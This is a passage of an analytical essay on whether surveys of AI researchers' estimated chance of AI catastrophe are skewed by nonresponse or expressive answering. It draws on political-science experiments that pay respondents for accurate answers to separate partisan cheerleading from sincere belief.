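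The 2023 survey also had 492 people who opened it and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts considers the scope for bias here small, but in the worst case, where all 492 would have answered below 5%, including them would reduce the share answering 5% or above from 57.8% to 49.1%. The majority would disappear only if about 94% of them would have answered below 5%, and many presumably left for reasons unrelated to the topic.

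The team offered payment to attract people whatever their opinions, so that any enthusiasts would make up a smaller share of respondents. Before the main mailing, it offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, and within days the team offered the money to everybody, including the unpaid group. The pilot is good evidence that payment increases participation, but it doesn't show whether payment makes the participants more representative. Testing that would require comparing the answers of paid and unpaid respondents, and the team gave up that comparison when it offered both groups money.

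The team looked up public information on random samples of 369 responders and 589 nonresponders. People in industry were only 61% as common among the responders, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. The payment may help explain the shortage of people from industry, since fifty dollars for a typical sixteen minutes probably means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large technology company.

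Some of these gaps in reply rates exceed the 1.37 ratio that would be enough to move the median off 5%. Researchers outside industry, for example, must have been at least one and a half times as likely to reply as those inside it. These gaps don't move the median that far because the underrepresented groups gave similar answers. Industry and academia both had a median of 5% for AI catastrophe. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about one in ten of the researchers, so representing them proportionally would have added about three women per hundred respondents. Seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

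More replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall figure, if anything. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for AI catastrophe, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

These comparisons cannot detect selection within a group. Of two men of the same age, in the same laboratory and with similar citation counts, one may answer the survey because he enjoys speculating about the future of AI, while the other ignores the invitation. Matching the sample to the field by gender, region and employer would not correct for that difference.

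### Researchers who had barely thought about it

Grace's best evidence on this point is a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the form illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would belong in that category. Even if everyone who chose it gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too.

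The 621 respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5% for AI catastrophe, so a high turnout among people already worried about AI cannot by itself explain the survey's 5% median.

It does not rule out every kind of selection, because the 621 also chose to reply. Suppose 200 researchers have never thought about the social impacts of advanced AI, and 80 of them would say 5% while 120 would say 1%, for a median of 1%. If the first group replies 20% of the time and the second 10%, the survey receives 16 answers of 5% and 12 of 1%. Its median for researchers with little prior interest is then 5% instead of 1%.

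Reply rates might differ in this way because people who like hypothetical questions are more willing both to complete a survey about the future and to give a strange outcome a probability of a few per cent. Others think long-range forecasts are worthless, so they would ignore the invitation, and would type 0% if made to answer. A vague invitation cannot prevent this, because people can see from the phrase "the future of AI progress" that the survey is about the future.

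The check also misses sceptics who have thought hard about the arguments. A researcher who has read them for years and considers them a distraction would be in the high-thought group, not among the 621. If such people refuse the survey, as Dietterich did, the high-thought group looks more worried than it would if they had answered, while the low-thought group is unaffected. This could explain some of the difference between the high-thought group's median of 9% and the low-thought group's 5%.

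A large bias seems unlikely, but a moderate one is entirely possible. The evidence rules out a large influx of activists among the respondents, but a reply ratio of 1.37 could arise without one, and none of the published checks is sensitive enough to rule out that ratio. Following up with a random sample of the people who declined would be more informative than any further analysis of those who replied.

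### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, social scientists at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries in a very different way. Only 3% named existential risk, and this result attracted attention. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present it as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

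The team began with 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before journals publish them. The team emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. People began 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318. The analysis covers the 4,260 people who finished and clicked "yes" on the consent form.

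O'Donovan and colleagues give the London survey's response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4% and contrasts that with 15% for its own survey, ESPAI. Both figures for the London survey are arithmetically correct. The 7.6% includes everyone who started, under a standard formula that counts partial responses, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the team analysed. ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question and excludes failed addresses. The next table compares the two surveys on the same basis, with every percentage calculated from all the addresses the teams wrote to.

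| | ESPAI 2023 | University College London 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's response rate was more than twice the London survey's under every definition, so AI Impacts is right about the ranking. With 4.3% responding, a correlation of 0.05 between people's opinions and whether they replied would reduce the London survey's effective sample to about 18 people. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. They also paid nobody, so interest in the subject was a larger part of people's reason to reply.

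The finding about existential risk comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, or about 126.

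That number depends partly on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers fears that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. "Disempowerment" had another 1.0%, and its sample answer included the phrase "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is close to the second half of ESPAI's definition of AI catastrophe. The three categories together come to at most 8.4%, or less if some answers had two of the labels. Not everyone who worries about control is thinking of a catastrophe, so a reasonable estimate is that between 3% and 8% of the respondents were thinking mainly of something like AI catastrophe.

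Nonresponse is unlikely to have hidden a much larger group of researchers who would name existential risk. If their true share were 10%, they would have to have been about a third as likely to reply as everyone else, and it is hard to think of a reason for so large a difference.

So the low figure is probably about right, and it is compatible with the ESPAI median because the two teams asked about different things. A researcher might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% and regard a flood of machine-made misinformation as practically certain. She would write "5%" when Grace's team asked for a probability, and "fake news" when O'Donovan's team asked for the one thing that worried her most. Both answers would be true, and the second would be the same if her probability of catastrophe were 1% or 10%.

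ESPAI's own respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation came first in the published ranking, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh. If respondents could have picked only one worry, extinction might well have been the choice of a small minority in that survey too.

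Few people rank their worries by multiplying each harm's probability by the number of lives at stake, which would perhaps put a 5% chance of extinction above any amount of misinformation. They may instead name a harm that is already happening, or one they feel able to do something about. The London result therefore refutes the idea that extinction preoccupies the typical AI researcher, which the ESPAI figures never showed, but it gives little reason to revise the median probability.

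O'Donovan and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence. This fits poorly with their own finding that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the questionnaire did not define the term. They also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as privileged forecasters, which has some merit given how poorly AI researchers have forecast progress in mathematics. When they say that ESPAI leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, they overlook ESPAI's eleven scenarios.

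### When the guest list decides the answer

A high response rate does not make a survey representative if the invited group is unusual. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, 65% responded, and their mean probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 24%. Among the hundred most-cited authors in AI, 29% responded and the mean was 8%. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence had the lowest response rate, 10%, and the lowest mean, 6%.

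Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had ignored their survey, so they selected some of the nonresponders and pressed them to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than the mean for their group, whereas sceptics would be expected to give later dates. Three responses prove very little, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledged, and the comparison covered the timing of AI, not its dangers. It remains one of the few attempts in this field to find out what nonresponders think.

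Surveys of people who work on AI risk produce much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The median answer was 20% for losing most of the future's potential value through too little technical safety research, and 30% for losing it because AI systems do not do what their operators intended. His response rate of 38% was more than double ESPAI's, but that does not make his figures a better estimate of what AI researchers think, because he surveyed people who had chosen their careers because of their views on these risks.

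Surveys of authors at the same conferences do not always agree with ESPAI. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and others questioned people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About 20% of those invited took part, a slightly higher rate than in any recent ESPAI round. Respondents gave probabilities for the same five long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

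This result counts against treating 5% as a fixed fact about the profession. Researchers might have been less worried in 2019, but ESPAI found 5% both before and after. The mix of people who replied may have been different, or the earlier questions may have put respondents in a different frame of mind. Many answers cluster on a few round numbers, so a modest change in who replies can move the median from one to the next.

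The same caution applies to the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023 only 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, against 38% who preferred faster progress. Opinion could have shifted that much in three eventful years, but the two surveys also put different questions to different people, and a small difference in response rates can produce a narrow majority. If researchers were evenly split, supporters of a slowdown would need to be only 1.22 times as likely as the others to reply to make up 55% of respondents. Supporters have an obvious reason to reply, because slowing AI down has become a political issue this year.

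## What happens to partisan answers when accuracy is paid

Political scientists test whether survey respondents mean what they say by paying them for correct answers and seeing whether their answers change. A higher response rate would not show this. Researchers have used the test almost entirely on American party politics, where supporters of the two parties can disagree even about facts. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, the last full year of Ronald Reagan's Republican presidency. When a national survey asked in 1988 how unemployment had changed since 1980, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats agreed.

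The political scientist Larry Bartels drew attention to these answers and took them as evidence that partisans perceive different realities. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) considered another explanation. Many of those Democrats may have known that unemployment had fallen, or could have worked it out, but gave the answer that reflected badly on Reagan.

### What a party-friendly answer is worth

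Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) built a small model of this choice in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In the model, a respondent likes giving true answers, likes giving answers that flatter her party, and may earn money for being correct. Her gains from truth and money depend on how likely she thinks the answer is to be right, but she enjoys flattering her party just as much if the answer is wrong.

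Let p be the probability she gives to the party-friendly answer, c the value she puts on cheering, and I the payment for a correct answer, all measured in units where the satisfaction of giving a true answer is worth 1. With two possible answers, she expects:

party-friendly answer: (1 + I) × p + c

other answer: (1 + I) × (1 − p)

She gives the party-friendly answer when c is greater than (1 + I) × (1 − 2p). If p is above one half, this always holds, because she believes the answer and would give it even if she took no pleasure in cheering. If p is below one half, she gives it only because she enjoys cheering, and a larger payment increases the expected money she loses by doing so.

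Suppose a survey asks three Democrats, Ann, Ben and Cara, whether unemployment rose or fell under Reagan. Each values a true answer at 10 cents and the pleasure of saying "rose" at 5 cents. The table gives the value of each answer in cents, first without payment and then with a 20-cent payment for a correct answer.

| | Chance given to "rose" | Unpaid: "rose" | Unpaid: "fell" | Paid: "rose" | Paid: "fell" |
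|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 8 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Ben | 45% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Cara | 80% | 13 | 2 | 29 | 6 |

Without payment, all three say "rose". With payment, only Ann changes her answer. Cara sincerely believes that unemployment rose, so the money gives her another reason to say so. Ben thinks "fell" is slightly more likely, but switching would raise his chance of being right only from 45% to 55%. That is worth 3 cents to him, less than the 5 cents at which he values cheering. He would switch only if the payment exceeded 50 cents. If he had thought the two answers equally likely, no payment would have changed his answer, because both would have had the same expected payment.

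Two Democrats still say "rose" when paid for accuracy, but their answers don't show whether both believe it. Paying for "don't know" as well tells them apart. If admitting ignorance is worth 5 cents to each respondent and the survey team adds 15 cents for it, "don't know" is worth a certain 20 cents. That is more than Ben can expect from either answer, but less than Ann expects from "fell" or Cara from "rose".

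### Half the gap for about 17 cents

Bullock's team tested twice whether paying for accuracy changes partisan answers. In October 2008 they put ten questions on politically charged facts, such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, to 419 Democrats and Republicans in a national internet survey. Respondents had 20 seconds for each question. The team told a randomly chosen group that each correct answer would earn an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, and valued each entry at about 17 cents.

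The team scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. On the eight questions where the unpaid group had shown a clear partisan gap, the average gap was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%. The team picked these questions by the size of the unpaid group's gap, so some will have qualified by luck. This probably exaggerated the unpaid gap a little, and therefore the reduction too.

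The second experiment was less exposed to this problem because the team chose the questions using answers people gave before hearing about any payment. In 2012, 795 Democrats and Republicans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, used a slider to estimate figures such as the change in unemployment under Bush. One group received a flat 50 cents. Another earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The last group could earn the same for correct answers, or between a fifth and a third as much for choosing "don't know".

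The average partisan gap was 14.5% of the scale among people paid a flat fee. Paying for correct answers cut it by 60%, to 5.8%, and also paying for "don't know" answers brought the total reduction to 80%, leaving a gap of 2.8%. On the question about unemployment under Bush, gaps of these sizes would put Democrats and Republicans 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points apart.

When "don't know" earned money, people chose it 48% of the time. Many chose it even when it earned only a fifth as much as a correct answer. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess would have earned about as much on average, and these people must have thought they could hardly do better than guess.

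The 80% figure should be read with care, because the team gave every "don't know" the same score whichever party the respondent supported. If everyone had chosen it, the gap would have been zero. If Democrats and Republicans chose it equally often, the people who still gave a figure must have been about 5.4% of the scale apart, nearly the same as the 5.8% among people paid only for correct answers. Paying for "don't know" therefore revealed that many partisan answers were based on little knowledge, but it doesn't seem to have made the remaining answers less partisan.

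### An appeal in red type

Prior and colleagues surveyed two nationally representative samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. They offered some respondents money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 they offered another group no money for accuracy but told them in a short message that the questions had right and wrong answers, and asked them in red type to answer "as accurately as you can".

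The team called an error congenial if it flattered the respondent's party and uncongenial if it did the opposite. Subtracting the share of uncongenial errors from the share of congenial ones gives a measure of partisan bias. Across both surveys, payment cut this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. The 2008 results are more surprising:

| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
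|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| Appeal only | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Asking people to answer accurately reduced partisan bias as much as paying them $2 a question to do so. If most of the bias had come from determined partisans who strongly valued cheering for their party, a short request in red text should have reduced it much less than the payment did.

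The appeal also left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. Bias fell because respondents made fewer errors that favoured their party and more that didn't. If they had known the truth and hidden it, they should have switched to the correct answer when they decided to be honest. Instead, they seem mostly to have replaced one wrong guess with another. The reductions of 6 or 7 points are imprecise, with standard errors of more than 3, but they suggest that a good part of the bias payment removes may not be "cheerleading".

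Mentioning President Bush in the question widened the partisan gap and roughly halved the effect of both prompts, though the halving could easily have been due to chance.

### The average over two decades

Later experiments have usually found smaller effects. In 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers, the average partisan gap was 19% of the scale under ordinary survey conditions. Treatments meant to make people more sincere or accurate reduced it to 14%, a fall of about a quarter. Paying for correct answers removed about a third of the gap. Requests for honesty or accuracy removed considerably less, so the large effect of the 2008 appeal was not typical. Only three of these experiments compared the two directly, and payment was clearly more effective in just one of them.

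Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar also found in 2021 that paying for correct answers shrank the partisan gap by a third, as Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. Peterson and Iyengar asked about topics such as climate change, gun sales and voter fraud, and let people choose a source of information before answering. Partisans preferred sources that leaned their way, and the chance of earning money did not change their choice. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that cheerleading inflates the gap only modestly and that partisans sincerely hold many of the mistaken beliefs they report.

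Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, says in Dolan (2025), *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, that about 40% of the published estimates find no effect. He suspects that more such estimates are unpublished.

### Rumours that people seem to believe

Paying for accuracy works best on subjects like economic statistics, where an official figure determines the correct answer. Political rumours are harder to test this way, because respondents may reject the authority that decides what is correct. Adam Berinsky therefore used other methods in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018). He studied Republicans who said that Barack Obama is a Muslim and Democrats who said that people in the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. None of his attempts to discourage insincere answers made much difference,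 and he concluded that there was very little expressive responding on either rumour.

Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, examined the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. In one survey of about 5,000 people, they asked some respondents to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. Others also read that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to say something good or bad about a politician. Republicans who saw neither message averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 (certain that Joe Biden would have won without fraud) to 1 (certain that he won through fraud). The messages changed that average by −0.005 and +0.019, differences small enough to be due to chance.

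In another survey the pair used a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Some respondents count how many statements on a list they agree with, while others do the same for a list that also includes the claim about fraud. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who believe the claim. Hiding answers did not reduce measured belief in fraud either.

Graham and Yair's most convincing evidence comes from bets. In November 2020, Trump's supporters were predicting that proof of fraud would keep him in office, and in the summer of 2021 they were predicting that it would return him to office by August. Graham and Yair let respondents bet on whether he would be president on the predicted date. They estimate from the bets that about 80% of the Republicans who made the first prediction were sincere, as were more than 90% of those who made the second. In the published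 version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), they again conclude that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim believed it.

Only about half of the people who "believed" the claim, in the sense of endorsing it, were confident that it was true. The other half thought it was more likely true than not.

Erik Nisbet, R. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond reached a similar conclusion by inventing falsehoods, some critical of Democrats and some of Republicans, and asking about them in eight waves of a survey during and after the 2020 campaign. Belief in the two kinds tended to be similar, whereas someone who endorses falsehoods to help a party should endorse those about its opponents far more readily than those about the party itself. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an account of the study from the Northwestern University research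 centre that Nisbet directs, states in its headline that they do.

### Paying for forecasts

The experiments closest to the ESPAI questions pay people for accurate predictions. For *Polarization and Public Health* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans in April 2020 to predict the number of COVID-19 cases in the coming weeks. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans did. The researchers offered randomly chosen respondents money for an accurate prediction and found no evidence that this narrowed the gap. They interpreted the gap as a real difference in belief.

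Five years later Graham did something similar with economic statistics. In April and May 2025, shortly after Trump had returned to office, he recruited more than 2,800 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website. They predicted official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. According to Dolan, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without payment and 0.38 with a $2 reward for a correct prediction, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. People offered the reward were evidently trying harder, since they took longer and left the survey page more often, presumably to look for information.

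Rholes and Wabitsch came to the opposite conclusion from Graham, although they also used Prolific and ran the second wave of their experiment only weeks before Graham's. They asked about 1,000 people in September 2024, and about another 1,000 in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the next year. Some respondents were promised a flat $4, to be paid a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were. Rholes and Wabitsch then calculated how far, on average, one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Paying for accuracy cut this distance by 75% in the first wave, from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and by 66% in the second, from 18.2 to 6.1.

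In the second wave, payment narrowed the partisan gap less when measured by medians than by means. Without payment, the median Democrat expected 5% inflation and the median Republican 1.8%. With payment, they expected 4% and 2%, so the gap shrank by a little over a third. Much of the larger reduction in the gap between means came from extreme answers. The mean forecast among unpaid Democrats was 14.9%, three times their median, and payment lowered it to 6.3%.

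Some of those extreme numbers probably came from carelessness rather than partisanship. In September 2024, payment also reduced the mean forecast of independents, who have no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because payment had its largest effect on Republicans while Biden was president and on Democrats once Trump was president. This pattern fits the idea that people whose party is out of power use high inflation forecasts to complain about the president.

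The results may differ from Graham's partly because of the task. People have more room to give extreme numbers when forecasting inflation a year ahead than when predicting a figure due out soon, and $10 is a larger incentive than $2. If so, how much payment reduces a partisan gap depends a good deal on how easily people can give an extreme answer to the question.

### The emptier photograph

In a few studies, people have given answers they could not have believed. Two days after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the size of the crowd was already a political dispute, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks began showing Americans a photograph of that crowd and one of the crowd at Obama's 2009 inauguration. They asked some respondents which photograph had more people in it. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, but about 15% of Republicans picked his photograph, compared with 4% of Democrats.

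Answering correctly required no knowledge of politics, and biased memory or poor guessing does not easily explain the difference between the parties. Robert Ross and Neil Levy repeated the test in an extended replication published in 2023 and again found expressive responding in support of Trump.

Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe (2022) found another clear case by comparing survey answers with voting records in Florida. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by post said in the survey that they usually voted in person.

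These studies establish that expressive responding happens, and the photograph results also give some idea of how common it is. If the 4% of Democrats who chose wrongly were careless, and Republicans were careless at the same rate, then about 11% of Republicans answered wrongly to support their side. Another 85% gave the correct answer, even though it was awkward for their side and they weren't paid for accuracy.

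### What payment changes

Payment can shrink a partisan gap by getting people to report what they already believed or by getting them to think harder. Someone like Ann, who knew the likely answer and withheld it, reports what she believed all along once she is paid. But many respondents improvise. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is in the White House. Her answer has a partisan tilt, but she isn't lying. With money at stake, she may remember that her neighbours have all found work and make a better guess, but that guess is no more sincere than her unpaid answer.

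Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap?*, show how much of a partisan gap can come from guessing. In 2017 they asked people on Mechanical Turk nine questions, including where Obama was born and whether global warming is happening. In a version styled like a typical commercial poll, with no "don't know" option and some encouragement to guess, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party. Adding a "don't know" option and telling respondents that it was fine not to know cut this gap to 21 points. That 40% reduction, achieved without paying for accuracy, is at least as large as those most payments have produced.

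People who know the truth but enjoy denying it have little reason to choose "don't know", so those who chose it would probably otherwise have guessed. The published version, *A Measurement Gap?* (2025), attributes the inflated gaps in its abstract mainly to "motivated guessing by the ignorant" rather than to knowledgeable people choosing answers they know to be wrong. Gaurav Sood co-authored both this paper and the 2015 experiments with the red-type appeal, which people often cite as evidence of cheerleading.

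Not all the evidence points this way. Graham's respondents tried harder for their $2, but their answers did not move closer together, as they should have if payment worked by making people think more carefully. Nor did Peterson and Iyengar's respondents look for more balanced information. On the other hand, people more attached to their party should enjoy cheering more, yet across the 44 studies payment and similar treatments narrowed the gap by about the same proportion among strong and weak partisans. John Bullock, who led the work on the cheerleading model, later reviewed the field with Gabriel Lenz in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. They concluded that partisan gaps often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their actual source is difficult to establish.

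Payment can also make answers less sincere. Suppose a Republican is 90% sure that fraud decided the 2020 election, and a university offers him a dollar for the correct answer. If he is just as sure that the professors running the survey will pay only for "no fraud", and he wants the dollar, he will say "no fraud". The survey team will then wrongly conclude that the payment revealed his true belief. Graham and Yair avoided this problem by using bets on Trump's return, because the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the evidence. Asking for an official statistic by name helps for the same reason. Neither solution works for a question with no agreed authority and no date on which the answer will be known.

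Another possible explanation is that paid respondents look up the answers. Bullock and colleagues set a 20-second limit and included obscure questions, such as the year of Bangladesh's independence, which few people could answer without help. Paid respondents did no better on these than unpaid ones, so looking up answers can't explain much of that result.

Hiding people's answers has been far less effective than paying them for accuracy. No list experiment in the 44 studies found clear evidence of expressive responding. This makes sense if people give partisan answers mainly for their own satisfaction, and *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* reports that expressive responding seems to depend more on such internal motives than on a wish to be heard by others. It also found that people who chose to answer questions about politicised rumours gave more partisan answers than those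 who chose not to. Expressive motives can therefore affect who answers a question as well as what they say.

Critics also dispute how much it matters whether the answers are insincere. Prior's team called their results bad news for survey research but good news for democracy, because partisans who know the facts could still act on them. In *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman consider the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous. They see many reported beliefs as flexible justifications for commitments people already have. On their view, someone who only half believes an election was stolen may behave much like someone who is sure of it.

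### When a gap remains

Payment has rarely eliminated a partisan gap, and the remaining gap is as hard to interpret as the part that disappears. It may reflect sincere disagreement, as Cara's answer did, or it may come from people who would have told the truth for more money. Two experiments that varied the payment did not establish that larger amounts reduce the gap more. In the 2012 experiment, 10 cents cut the gap by 56% and $1 cut it by 80%, but 75 cents had a smaller effect than 10 cents, and the estimates for individual amounts were too imprecise to establish a trend. Peterson and Iyengar also found no convincing evidence that larger payments had larger effects.

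Some of the remaining gap will come from people like Ben, who prefer the party-friendly answer because they have almost no idea which answer is right. Raising the payment is a poor way to change their answers, since they don't expect to earn much more by switching. Most experiments have paid only for correct answers, so their results can't distinguish people like Ben from people like Cara.

Bullock and colleagues describe their reductions as a lower bound on expressive responding, because some people who answer expressively will always turn down a small payment. This holds only if payment does nothing except discourage expressive answers. If payment also improves people's guesses, or leads them to guess what the researcher will pay for, part of the reduction has another cause, and the true amount of expressive responding could be smaller than the reduction. The one-third average is therefore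 neither a minimum nor a maximum. In a typical study, the partisan gap is 19% of the scale, and paying for accuracy removes about 6 points. Perhaps all 6 points were expressive, along with some of the other 13, or perhaps most of the 6 came from careless guesses that improved with payment.

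## Whether AI researchers' answers are expressive too

The partisan experiments bear on the 5% figure only if AI researchers resemble partisans in the ways that matter. A sceptic who wants to carry the results over has to defend four claims:

- A researcher's view of AI risk marks which group she belongs to, much as a view of the economy marks a Democrat or a Republican.
- An anonymous survey still gives her an occasion to express that membership.
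- Expression pushes answers in one direction, towards higher probabilities.
- Researchers do not act as if they believed the numbers they give.

If the claims about membership, anonymity and direction are all true, expressive responding could have raised the median. The sceptic offers the claim about conduct as evidence that it did. The claim about direction matters as much as the others, because exaggeration on both sides would spread the answers out but may leave the median unchanged.

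### Two loose camps

The most direct evidence on group membership comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Their ratings of nine statements on a five-point scale formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

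Clusters like these could form because researchers have picked sides or simply because their views are consistent. Field notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer". But anyone who thinks we can always switch AI off also has a good reason to think the danger is overstated. Party politics also groups opinions that have no such connection. For example, an American's view of gun control helps to predict their view of climate change. The closest example in Field's data is a correlation of 0.33 between believing that some AIs may deserve moral concern and believing that AIs will develop self-preservation drives, but someone who thinks of AI as an agent could have arrived at both views without taking a side.

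Researchers' answers also fit only loosely into opposing camps. Agreement that human-level AI is too far off to worry about has a correlation of 0.33 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. And 77% of participants said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, whereas loyal members of opposing camps would agree with only one.

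Field's own explanation is mostly about how much participants knew. Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the vocabulary tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

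Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the correlations are too weak for this to explain much. The strongest one between vocabulary and these beliefs is −0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation. It is also unclear which comes first, because people who already worry may seek out the research. A student who joins a safety group will pick up its vocabulary along with its opinions, so knowing a term can partly be a sign of belonging to the group.

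Field also ran an experiment that might have shown whether sceptics lacked information or were expressing an identity. Participants rated the statements again after reading a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article on AI that left out existential risk. If sceptics had never encountered the arguments, the warnings should have changed their minds, but opinions barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result also doesn't distinguish loyalty from conviction, because few people with either motive would give up a view after five minutes' reading.

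Field did not ask participants whether they identified with a camp or how they felt about the other one, so we can't tell from the survey whether group loyalty shaped their answers. The clearest sign of a distinct group is the difference in answers by occupation. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people often choose that career because they are already worried. Group loyalty plausibly influences the answers of a small group of specialists, but there is little sign that the typical author at a machine-learning conference identifies with either camp.

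### Named and anonymous forecasters

Economists who forecast growth and inflation for a living answer some surveys under their own names and others anonymously, which makes them a useful comparison for the claim about anonymity.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, describe two reasons a forecaster might publish a number she does not believe. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, while her honest forecast is 3%. If she fears being wrong alone, she may publish 2.5%. If most of the attention goes to whoever comes closest, she may publish 4%, because being right brings more attention when few others are. They fitted a model of both motives to Business Week forecasts for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters seemed to give their private information about twice the weight it deserved, which suggests a wish to stand out, though overconfidence would produce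 the same pattern.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tries to relieve both pressures by publicly identifying participants in its Survey of Professional Forecasters only by a code number. The effect on their answers is unclear. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in the Business Week survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became more established. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, tested this on the Philadelphia survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark thought a difference in method between the surveys could account for both findings. Anonymity may be part of the explanation, since only the Philadelphia survey is anonymous.

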